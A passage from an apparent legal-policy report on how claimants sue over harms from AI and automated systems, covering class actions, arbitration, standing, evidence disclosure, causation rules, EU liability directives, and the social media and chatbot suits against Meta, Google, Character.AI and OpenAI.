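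Even if the plaintiffs won, the court would still have to decide what each person lost. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers made about 27 million offers in 2024 on more than 356 million applications through Workday, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants would have failed even under a fair system. If bias cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8 to 6 per cent, two of every 100 such applicants would have lost an offer, and nobody could say which two. Lin has suggested that the court might decide liability and any injunction for the whole group, then consider damages person by person. For a collective of this size, the damages stage could take longer than all the earlier stages of the case combined.

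### Why was the SafeRent case easier to settle?

Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered most of the rent. The management company turned her down because SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening software, had given her 324 points when she needed 443. She and another renter sued in 2022. They alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it was based on credit history and did not account for the value of housing vouchers.

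SafeRent also argued that it did not make the decisions, but the judge let the discrimination claim against it proceed. In November 2024 she approved a class settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the scoring.

The claims were much more alike than those against Workday. They all concerned one type of score in one state, the alleged flaw was the same for everyone, and the people affected were easy to identify because they had vouchers. Louis also knew she was refused the flat because of a score, since the management company told her, whereas a job applicant who hears nothing from an employer doesn't know whether a score was the reason.

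Still, the SafeRent settlement is weak evidence that a court would certify a class the defendant opposes. When both sides want to settle, the judge must check that the questions class members share outweigh their individual ones and that the deal is fair, but does not have to ask whether a trial of all the claims would be manageable. SafeRent had stopped opposing the class by the time it settled, whereas Workday is fighting certification in its case.

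### Contracts that forbid group claims

Many people never reach certification because they have agreed to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T after it charged them about $30 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and banned class claims. California's courts often refused to enforce such bans in consumer contracts, since few people would pursue $30 alone, but in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. The Court enforced a similar ban in 2013, although proving the claim would have cost more than the claimant could win, and upheld such bans in employment contracts in 2018.

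A company still has to show that the customer agreed to arbitration. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a class action over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, a paid version of xAI's chatbot, because the sign-up page did not display the terms prominently enough. A page that displayed them more prominently would fix this problem for future customers.

Some law firms responded with *mass arbitration*, in which thousands of clients each file an individual claim at once. The company usually has to pay most of the arbitration fees, so the filings alone put pressure on it to settle. In 2019, about 5,000 couriers for the delivery company DoorDash demanded arbitration, which meant more than $9 million in fees for the company. DoorDash tried to avoid the arbitrations, and the judge noted the irony that it now wanted a class settlement. Amazon dropped its arbitration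 clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims, many about recordings by its Echo speakers.

Companies have since found ways to weaken the tactic. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for instance, grouped similar claims brought by the same lawyers into batches of up to 50. The main US arbitration organisation has cut the fees due when a mass filing begins. In 2024 a federal appeals court overturned an order that Samsung pay about $4 million in arbitration fees. Some 35,000 customers had sought to arbitrate claims that its devices had scanned faces in their photos. But another appeals court refused that year to enforce the ticket seller Live Nation's rules for mass claims because they were so one-sided.

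Mass arbitration restores some of the plaintiffs' bargaining power, but only for people who have already hired a lawyer. The hearings are also private, so a win doesn't help other people discover that the same system harmed them.

Arbitration can affect who hears about a collective action. The travel nursing agency Aya Healthcare is asking an appeals court to rule that it need not notify 400,000 workers of a wage suit before a judge decides whether they must arbitrate. The company argues that notifying them would force it to solicit lawsuits against itself, according to Law360's *Aya Health Tells 9th Circ. It Needn't Seek Suits Against Itself*.

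### Who counts as injured?

A federal court can hear a claim only from someone with *standing*, which requires a real injury. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how much of a class this rule can remove. The credit bureau TransUnion sold a product that compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The product checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

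A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people with false alerts in their TransUnion files. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that only 1,853 of them had standing to seek damages over the alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. The other 6,332 lacked standing because there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had seen their alerts during the period in question. Under the ruling, a right to sue created by Congress does not give standing to people whom the breach did not harm.

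The same distinction could divide people scored by AI, because a low score that an employer never opened resembles an alert that TransUnion never sent. The definition of the Workday collective partly addresses this problem by requiring members to show that the software's result went to an employer or led to an automatic rejection. Lin also held that applicants made to compete on unequal terms can seek an injunction regardless of their qualifications, but she noted that qualifications could matter for damages.

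The rule also weakens laws that penalise the mere use of an unlawful tool, because a federal court may find that many people exposed to the tool were not injured. *TransUnion* does not bind state courts. Illinois's highest court held in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric law without showing harm beyond the violation itself. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a federal court may certify a damages class that includes some uninjured people. It took up the question in 2025 but then dismissed the case.

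### Why do so few people claim their money?

A settlement often requires class members to fill in a form, and most don't. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, studied 149 consumer class actions in a 2019 report. In the median settlement with a claims process, 9 per cent of the people notified made a claim. When the agency gave larger settlements more weight, the average was 4 per cent. For notice campaigns that relied on email, it was about 3 per cent.

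How much this matters to the company depends on the terms of the settlement. Suppose that 100,000 people each lose $100. If the company pays only those who claim, and 4 per cent do, it pays $400,000 for $10 million of harm. If it puts a fixed $10 million into a fund, it pays the full amount however few people claim, although the court must then decide what to do with any unclaimed money. For deterrence, the size of the fund therefore matters more than the number of claims.

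The share of people who claim is not always low. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that it had scanned Illinois users' faces without consent, and about 22 per cent of the class applied. Facebook could reach them through its own site, and each stood to get several hundred dollars. A settlement that pays people automatically is better still, and it works if the company knows who they are and what they lost. A lender usually knows both, but a hiring vendor may have an old email address and not know whether the applicant would have got the job.

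### Europe's alternative

Under the European Union's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, consumer organisations approved by a member state can sue a company on consumers' behalf for an injunction or for *redress*, such as compensation or a refund. The directive covers breaches of several dozen EU laws, including the data protection regulation and the AI Act.

An approved organisation can use the same lawyers and experts in case after case, so consumers get an experienced litigant on their side without having to find one. However, the losing side generally pays the winner's costs, and few consumer organisations can afford to lose often. Each member state decides whether its own residents must opt in to a claim for redress, but consumers who live in another member state must always opt in. A cross-border claim over a single AI system therefore has the same opt-in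 problem as the Workday collective.

The directive also protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone applying for a job probably doesn't qualify, and the EU's main discrimination laws are not on the list. A European job applicant in Mobley's position would need another legal route, perhaps a data protection rule that lets non-profit organisations represent individuals who authorise them.

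Even consumers may not form a recognisable group. Sandra Wachter, a scholar of technology law at Oxford, argued in 2022 that algorithms sort people into categories that discrimination law does not protect, such as dog owners or people who scroll quickly. Some of these categories have no everyday name. The directive fits such groups badly because an organisation seeking redress must tell the court which consumers are affected. If an insurer's software charges more to people with some combination of browser, typing speed and shopping hours, those people won't know they are in the same group, no association represents them, and the group may change when the insurer retrains the model.

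This is less of an obstacle to an injunction. The directive doesn't require the organisation to prove that any individual consumer lost money, and consumers don't have to sign up. A consumer body could therefore get a court to stop the insurer's pricing without naming anyone who overpaid, but it could not get refunds for those customers unless the insurer's records identified them.

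## Can they prove what the system did and that it harmed them?

If an insurer's pricing model overcharges people, the insurer holds most of the evidence, and a claimant may start with little more than a bill. To win, the claimant has to find out what the model did and show that they would have paid less without the fault.

### Why do claimants need evidence to get evidence?

In US federal courts, each side must hand over relevant evidence in discovery if it is worth the cost of producing. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied how companies and public bodies resist doing so. They started with a casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed the citations and searched legal databases with AI tools. They also included cases about older software because few suits over modern AI have reached a final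 judgment. Their 13 cases and groups of cases are not a random sample, so they are better evidence of how defendants resist disclosure than of how often they succeed.

A company may argue that the claimant doesn't need the evidence because a published description of its method is enough, its own tests already show the system works, or a person made the decision and the software hardly mattered. It may also argue that handing the evidence over would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or involve too much data. In a copyright suit against Meta, a judge refused to order disclosure of the raw data behind some of its training examples, relying on a technical paper in which Meta had called the data "massive".

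These arguments can leave a claimant needing the evidence to justify a request for it. Suppose a rejected applicant asks for a hiring program's source code, and the vendor replies that its public description is enough. The applicant must then identify a flaw that the description leaves out, but may need the code to find one. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22. They call the wider problem the *privatization of proof*, in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

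They list seven things that developers and deployers usually have and claimants usually lack. The cases they describe include an example of each.

| What the claimant lacks | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced partly on the basis of a risk score, could see the score and his own answers but not how the program weighed them. |
| Data | The tenant-screening company CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants it had matched with a criminal record, so nobody could compare match rates by race. |
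| Documentation | Homeowners who accuse the insurer State Farm of racial bias could not get most of the training materials that might show whether its staff simply follow its software. |
| Logs | Newspapers suing OpenAI learned almost a year into the case that it had not been preserving all of ChatGPT's output. |
| Expertise | In a suit over Michigan's automated benefit-fraud system, the court barred the claimants' algorithm expert because their lawyers had not followed the disclosure rules. |
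| Compute | The newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. After more than 150 hours of work, they lost the programs and results on one of them, and each side blamed the other. |
| Infrastructure | Michigan's benefits agency proposed printing claimants' records screen by screen and scanning the pages. Lawyers for its contractors said that a single database query would export everything. |

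One kind of access can often replace another. An applicant who can't see the source code may not need it if they can run thousands of test applications through the program. But no form of access helps if no one ever created the evidence. Idaho had never tested the program that cut disabled people's care budgets. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the company said it had no bias evaluation data for one tool because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", and the judge accepted this. If courts accept such answers, companies that never test for bias are safer in litigation.

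### The fight over DNA software

The largest set of comparable rulings concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which a party sought TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused the request in 21.

All 24 were criminal cases, so the figure doesn't predict how a job applicant or patient would do in civil discovery, where the rules are broader. Later courts also relied on earlier rulings, so the decisions were not independent. Still, most courts thought a description of the method was enough, even though the defendants risked prison.

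The California Court of Appeal took that view in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* in 2015. It reasoned that the defence expert didn't need TrueAllele's code, partly because she had shown that she understood how the program worked. The court also relied on published studies, although the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had produced much of this evidence and had a financial interest in the result.

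In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order. It noted that TrueAllele's maker or law enforcement had done 35 of the 36 validation studies. The version used in Pickett's case was also newer than any tested in those studies. The company had offered to let the defence inspect the code, but only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes, and with a $1 million penalty for a leak.

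Pickett's lawyers could also point to a rival program called FST. In 2016 a federal judge ordered disclosure of FST's code, and reviewers found that the program dropped some of the DNA data in a way that could overstate the evidence against a defendant. Earlier tests had missed this. Pickett had a concrete reason to suspect that a description of a program might not reveal an error, but only because an earlier defendant had won access to similar software and the findings had become public.

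### A proposed test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose that judges decide requests for AI evidence in three steps.

1. **Would more access matter?** The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. **Is the request proportionate?** The judge works out the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basic facts of the claim. For an applicant alleging bias, this might mean running test applications, seeing the employer's settings and getting a sample of past applications without names. The judge then compares the ratio of benefit to risk for that minimum with the ratio for what the claimant requested. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
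3. **Can the company offer something safer?** It may propose a neutral expert or supervised testing, provided that the claimant could prove the same things. It may even let the jury assume the worst instead of disclosing the evidence.

The test's best feature is that a claimant who passes the first step and asks for only the minimum always passes the second. A company could no longer defeat such a request just by claiming trade secrecy.

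The test's arithmetic is less convincing. Suppose the minimum access is worth $200,000 to the claimant and poses a $20,000 risk to the company, a ratio of 10. Adding the source code raises the benefit to $500,000 and the risk to $100,000, a ratio of 5. The larger request fails, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by $400,000, compared with $180,000 for the minimum. The test also measures benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access, so a huge model counts as valuable evidence because it was expensive to build, even if it would not help prove the claim.

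The first step may also bring back the circular problem, because it asks the judge to decide whether the applicant could win with all the company's evidence, which neither the judge nor the applicant has seen. The test would work better if judges required only a plausible reason to think that the evidence would help.

### Did a program or a doctor decide? *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. His insurer, an affiliate of UnitedHealth, later stopped paying for his care, and appeals on his behalf did not restore the payments.

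His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth cut off care by following nH Predict, a program that projects how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility. According to the complaint, managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the projection and disciplined or fired those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies the allegations, saying the program is only a guide and physicians make the decisions.

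The complaint puts nH Predict's error rate at about 90 per cent, but no court has made that finding. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If 100,000 people were denied care, 200 appealed and 180 won, nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The people with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal.

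In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let the patients sue for breach of contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the policy documents, in which UnitedHealth promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The patients can therefore win by proving that UnitedHealth let nH Predict make those decisions instead, without having to prove that the program was inaccurate.

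In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to divide discovery into two stages. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, and the company would then have asked the judge to rule in its favor before discovery went further. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because this would cause delay and duplicate work, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The first stage would also have left out the most useful evidence, since a doctor's signature on eight files would not show whether doctors across the company felt free to disagree with the program.

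On 9 March 2026 Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce a great deal more. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company had to hand over documents about

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on nursing and rehabilitation claims when it bought naviHealth
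- the pay, evaluation and discipline of staff who make recommendations about such care
- the work of its internal AI Review Board
- government investigations into its use of AI on these claims.

Elkins refused to order disclosure of the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, because they were not relevant to a contract claim. The patients can probably do without them, because their claim depends mainly on how staff used the program, and managers' instructions may show that better than code would. The same refusal would weaken a claim that the program itself was biased or badly designed much more.

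The order also covers documents from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the patients can compare its practices before and after. The comparison matters because agreement between doctors and the program proves little by itself. If doctors accept 99 per cent of its projections, the projections may be very good or the doctors may be afraid to depart from them. A sudden change in denials when UnitedHealth began using the program would be more revealing. Elkins cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The patients could cite that report before seeing any internal documents, which most claimants can't do.

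According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, UnitedHealth missed its first deadline for producing the documents, citing the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years. The patients did not oppose a one-month extension. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the patients until 31 December to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip because Elkins told both sides in September 2026 to propose further extensions.

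UnitedHealth has also added a defence against the patients' argument that everyone in the proposed class overpaid because they bought a plan in which clinical staff made the decisions and got something worth less. The defence is the *filed-rate doctrine*, which generally stops customers from claiming that a regulator-approved price was too high. The patients objected in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known about their overpayment theory since 2023. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September after a hearing.

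No judge or jury has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists estates suing in place of at least five of the eight original patients.

The argument that people made the decision has worked better where the defendant made no such promise. CoreLogic flagged Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man, to a landlord over a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. The landlord had set up the software so that its leasing staff could see only that a record existed. In 2026 a federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claim, because the company's conduct was not the *proximate cause* of the landlord's refusal, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to count in law.

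### How can a group prove harm when none of its members can?

Even if claimants learn what a system did, they still have to prove that it caused their harm. Tawainna Anderson is suing TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who tried a dangerous challenge she had seen on the app. Anderson has to show that TikTok's recommendations led her daughter to attempt it, not just that the videos appeared in her feed. As the Woburn families found with leukaemia, proof that something can cause an injury isn't enough to show that it caused a particular person's injury.

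Civil courts in the US generally ask whether the defendant's fault *more likely than not* caused the injury. This rule can leave a whole group without compensation. Suppose a hiring program screens 1,000 qualified applicants over 40. A fair program would reject 100 of them, but this one rejects 150. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries, so the group has strong evidence that the program harmed some of its members. But the excess is only 50 of the 150 rejections, so these numbers alone can't show that any particular applicant was more likely than not rejected because of the program's unfairness.

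Yet 100 of the 150 would have been rejected anyway, so each of the 150 applicants has only a one in three chance of being among the 50 who lost out because of the program. If they sue separately with no other evidence, all of them should lose, and the company pays nothing for 50 wrongful rejections.

The next table assumes that each wrongful rejection costs the applicant $10,000 and that every rejected applicant sues. Under a *proportional* rule, like the one Wilf-Townsend suggests for the brokerage's customers, each rejected applicant would receive the loss multiplied by the probability that the program caused it.

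| Applicants rejected | Rejections above 100 | Chance that the program caused a given rejection | Company pays under the usual rule | Company pays under a proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 9% | $0 | $100,000 |
| 150 | 50 | 33% | $0 | $500,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 201 | 101 | 50.2% | $2,010,000 | $1,010,000 |
| 300 | 200 | 67% | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Under the usual rule, a company can double the number of rejections from 100 to 200 without paying anything. If it rejects one more applicant, it pays about $2 million, because all 201 applicants win, including the 100 whom a fair program would have rejected. Under a proportional rule, the company pays for the harm it does, however many applicants it rejects.

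The one-in-three figure assumes that the program rejected the same 100 people a fair program would have rejected, plus 50 more. But a biased program may also accept people whom a fair one would have turned down. Suppose it wrongly rejected 80 applicants and wrongly accepted 30. The total is still 150 rejections, but 80 of them are now wrongful, so each rejected applicant has a 53 per cent chance of having been harmed and could win under the usual rule. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have made the same point about disease.

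The totals alone don't show which of these two situations occurred. An expert could find out by running all 1,000 applications through a fair program and comparing the results with the original decisions, but would need both the applications and those decisions. Applicants may therefore need disclosure to prove causation as well as bias.

State Farm raises a different problem with group statistics. A survey of about 800 of its customers found that Black homeowners were 39 per cent more likely to have to send extra paperwork with a claim. State Farm says no one can tell from such a gap whether its software or its staff caused it. The claimants want records of what each tool recommended on each claim and what staff then did, which could separate the software's effect from the staff's. The first stage of discovery produced about 14,700 pages but no data on individual claims.

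Discrimination law makes causation somewhat easier for applicants to prove. Once employees have proved a general pattern of discrimination, the employer usually has to show that a particular person would have been turned down anyway. But the Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* that the employer must be allowed to do this person by person, which is slow in a case with thousands of applicants. The overpayment theory in *Lokken* avoids this problem because, if every customer paid for decisions by clinical staff and didn't get them, nobody has to prove that a doctor would have approved their care.

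### Market-share liability and its limits

Sometimes claimants know what harmed them but not which company was responsible. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and by the time the daughters of women who took it fell ill, few families could identify the maker.

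In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay her damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Under this *market-share liability*, a company with 20 per cent of sales pays 20 per cent of every valid claim. If 1,000 women each lost $100,000, it would pay $20 million, about what it would owe if every woman could identify the maker.

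Critics object that the rule makes companies pay people they may never have harmed. Several state supreme courts, including those of Illinois, Iowa and Missouri, rejected it in DES cases. The rule also requires reliable sales records from decades earlier, and claimants may lose part of their damages if some makers have closed.

Market-share liability also works properly only if every company's product is equally dangerous, and AI products rarely are. Suppose an abusive fake image could have come from either of two image generators. One has 60 per cent of users and blocks nearly all such requests, while the other has 40 per cent and blocks none. The rule would make the careful company pay most of the damages. Courts could instead divide the damages by each company's share of the risk, but they would need the companies' internal test results to estimate it.

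Most AI claimants need the rule less because they know whose system they used or can find out from an employer's contracts. Proportional recovery better fits a rejected applicant's problem.

US courts already accept something like proportional recovery in medicine. In many states, a patient whose chance of survival fell from 40 to 20 per cent because of a late diagnosis can recover for the lost chance, although they would probably have died anyway. Extending the idea to every kind of claim has three serious drawbacks:

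- As in the brokerage example, it underpays the people who were actually harmed and pays others for no loss at all.
- It could encourage suits over tiny probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of having lost $10,000 is worth $100, far less than the cost of deciding the claim.
- It makes everything depend on the number of rejections a fair system would have produced. If experts put that number at 120 instead of 100, the company's bill falls from $500,000 to $300,000.

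The last two are good reasons to reserve proportional recovery for large groups with solid statistics. The first matters less when nobody would otherwise get anything.

### What will Europe's new product liability rules change?

The European Union has chosen to make proof easier. Its Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and, as Inside Privacy notes, expressly covers AI and other software. In Europe, a developer could not escape strict liability by calling a chatbot a service, as OpenAI is trying to do in San Francisco.

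The directive also addresses the circle that Cen and colleagues describe. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If a product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

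A further presumption applies to very complex products. If proving a defect or its effect would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The directive's preamble adds that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to establish this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) still gave that date when it was updated in August 2026. Many countries were running late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by the summer, and another twelve countries had prepared draft laws. A directive generally does not bind private companies until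 a country adopts it, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after they take effect, as HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains. Someone hurt by a chatbot released in 2025 would normally rely on national laws based on the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless the developer has since modified the chatbot substantially.

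The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Under its preamble, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely economic loss do not by themselves create liability. The directive would therefore greatly help a European family in the position of those suing OpenAI, but would not help a rejected job applicant. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it gives little help against an employer or insurer that uses a sound product badly.

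The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the directive could have helped with discrimination claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

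European job applicants still have the EU's discrimination laws, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant presents facts that suggest it. But those facts are hard to find. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, for a job whose requirements she appeared to meet. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, although a national court could count the company's silence against it.

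## How have suits over automated systems ended so far?

Some claimants have overcome the problems of cost, grouping and proof, and a few groups have won very large sums. The largest sums have gone to groups whose members mostly lost little each, under laws that fix a sum in advance or let them reclaim an exact amount. Families of people who died after using a chatbot have settled confidentially or are still waiting for a trial.

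### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to award damages over the design of social media platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley (K.G.M. in court papers), had started using YouTube at six and Instagram later in childhood. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms in ways that fostered addictive use and contributed to her mental illness. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta liable for $4.2 million of the total and Google for $1.8 million.

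The companies mostly contested causation. They pointed to the plaintiff's medical records, which described abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). But on causation, the jury had to find only that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in her illness, California's usual test when an injury has several causes. Her lawyers had internal documents, including one in which Meta said of future teenage users that "we must bring them in as tweens".

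The verdict was still close. After more than a week of deliberation, the jurors split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages. A civil verdict in California needs nine of twelve votes, so one more dissenter would have left the damages undecided.

Kaley's lawyers also had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that had stopped most earlier suits of this kind. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. A teenager who develops an eating disorder after watching strangers' diet videos can't hold the platform liable for publishing them.

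The lawyers therefore blamed features that the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and beauty filters. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a suit over a car crash that killed three young men. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and their parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The claim didn't depend on anything another user had posted, so Section 230 didn't apply.

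The argument is harder to make about a feed, because infinite scroll harms nobody without posts to scroll through, and a company can say that the posts caused the harm. Meta and YouTube raised this objection throughout the trial, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. If the appeals court decides that Kaley's claim was really about content, many of the roughly 2,000 related suits could fail along with hers.

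The award is tiny for Meta. Jurors heard that its stockholders' equity was about $217 billion, more than 50,000 times its share of the award. The verdict matters mainly because this was a test case for similar suits. If all 2,000 suits ended with the same award, the companies would owe $12 billion. But one courtroom would need about 300 years to try them all at eight weeks each, so nearly all will have to settle or be decided by a shared legal ruling.

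The defendants in the second Los Angeles trial all settled before it had properly begun. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta followed during jury selection on 30 October (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), leaving Snap as the only defendant. Three days later, Snap settled with the two teenagers who had sued (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

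Organisations that say they bore the cost of other people's injuries have done worse in the state courts. In November a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### What has happened to the chatbot cases?

Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for chatbot developers, because their own models write the words. The company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, relied on the constitutional protection of free speech instead.

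Megan Garcia sued the chatbot maker Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, including wrongful death. Conway declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas a character expressed.

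In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Garcia got a result about 15 months after suing, which is very fast by the standards of asbestos or tobacco litigation. But no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so it remains one trial judge's opinion and does not bind the courts in San Francisco.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. This is unusually good evidence for a claimant, and much better than the asbestos installers had, because it links a particular user to particular conversations and suggests that the company could have known of the danger.

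OpenAI gave a different account of the same conversations in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and barred users from getting around safeguards.

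The history of suicidal thoughts is probably the stronger point. The jury in Kaley's case held companies liable to someone with serious earlier problems, but by a narrow margin, and another jury may decide differently. The lawyers in the newer suits seem to be aware of this risk. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, the Lebanese boy, had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

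On 3 February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT suits. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together cases from several counties under the number JCCP 5431. There were twelve cases at first, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by December. Some of the plaintiffs are surviving users who say that long conversations with ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. They may find it harder than a bereaved family to show what they lost, but they can testify about what happened.

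Judge Ethan Schulman now manages the cases against OpenAI. Focal News describes the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as central, but it may matter less than that, because the families suing OpenAI have also pleaded negligence. In October 2023 Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims in the social media cases, reasoning that the platforms were not products in the legal sense, but she let negligence claims go ahead. Kaley then won on negligence. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would therefore make the families' cases harder without ending them. They would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew and failed to do, which makes internal documents more important.

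No jury had decided any of these cases by the start of December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. Rulings elsewhere have mostly concerned preliminary questions:

- In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes clear that he was deciding whether a similar state case made the federal one unnecessary. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.
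- In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- A woman who said her former partner was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her got an order within days of suing in April. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge also made OpenAI hand over his chat logs.

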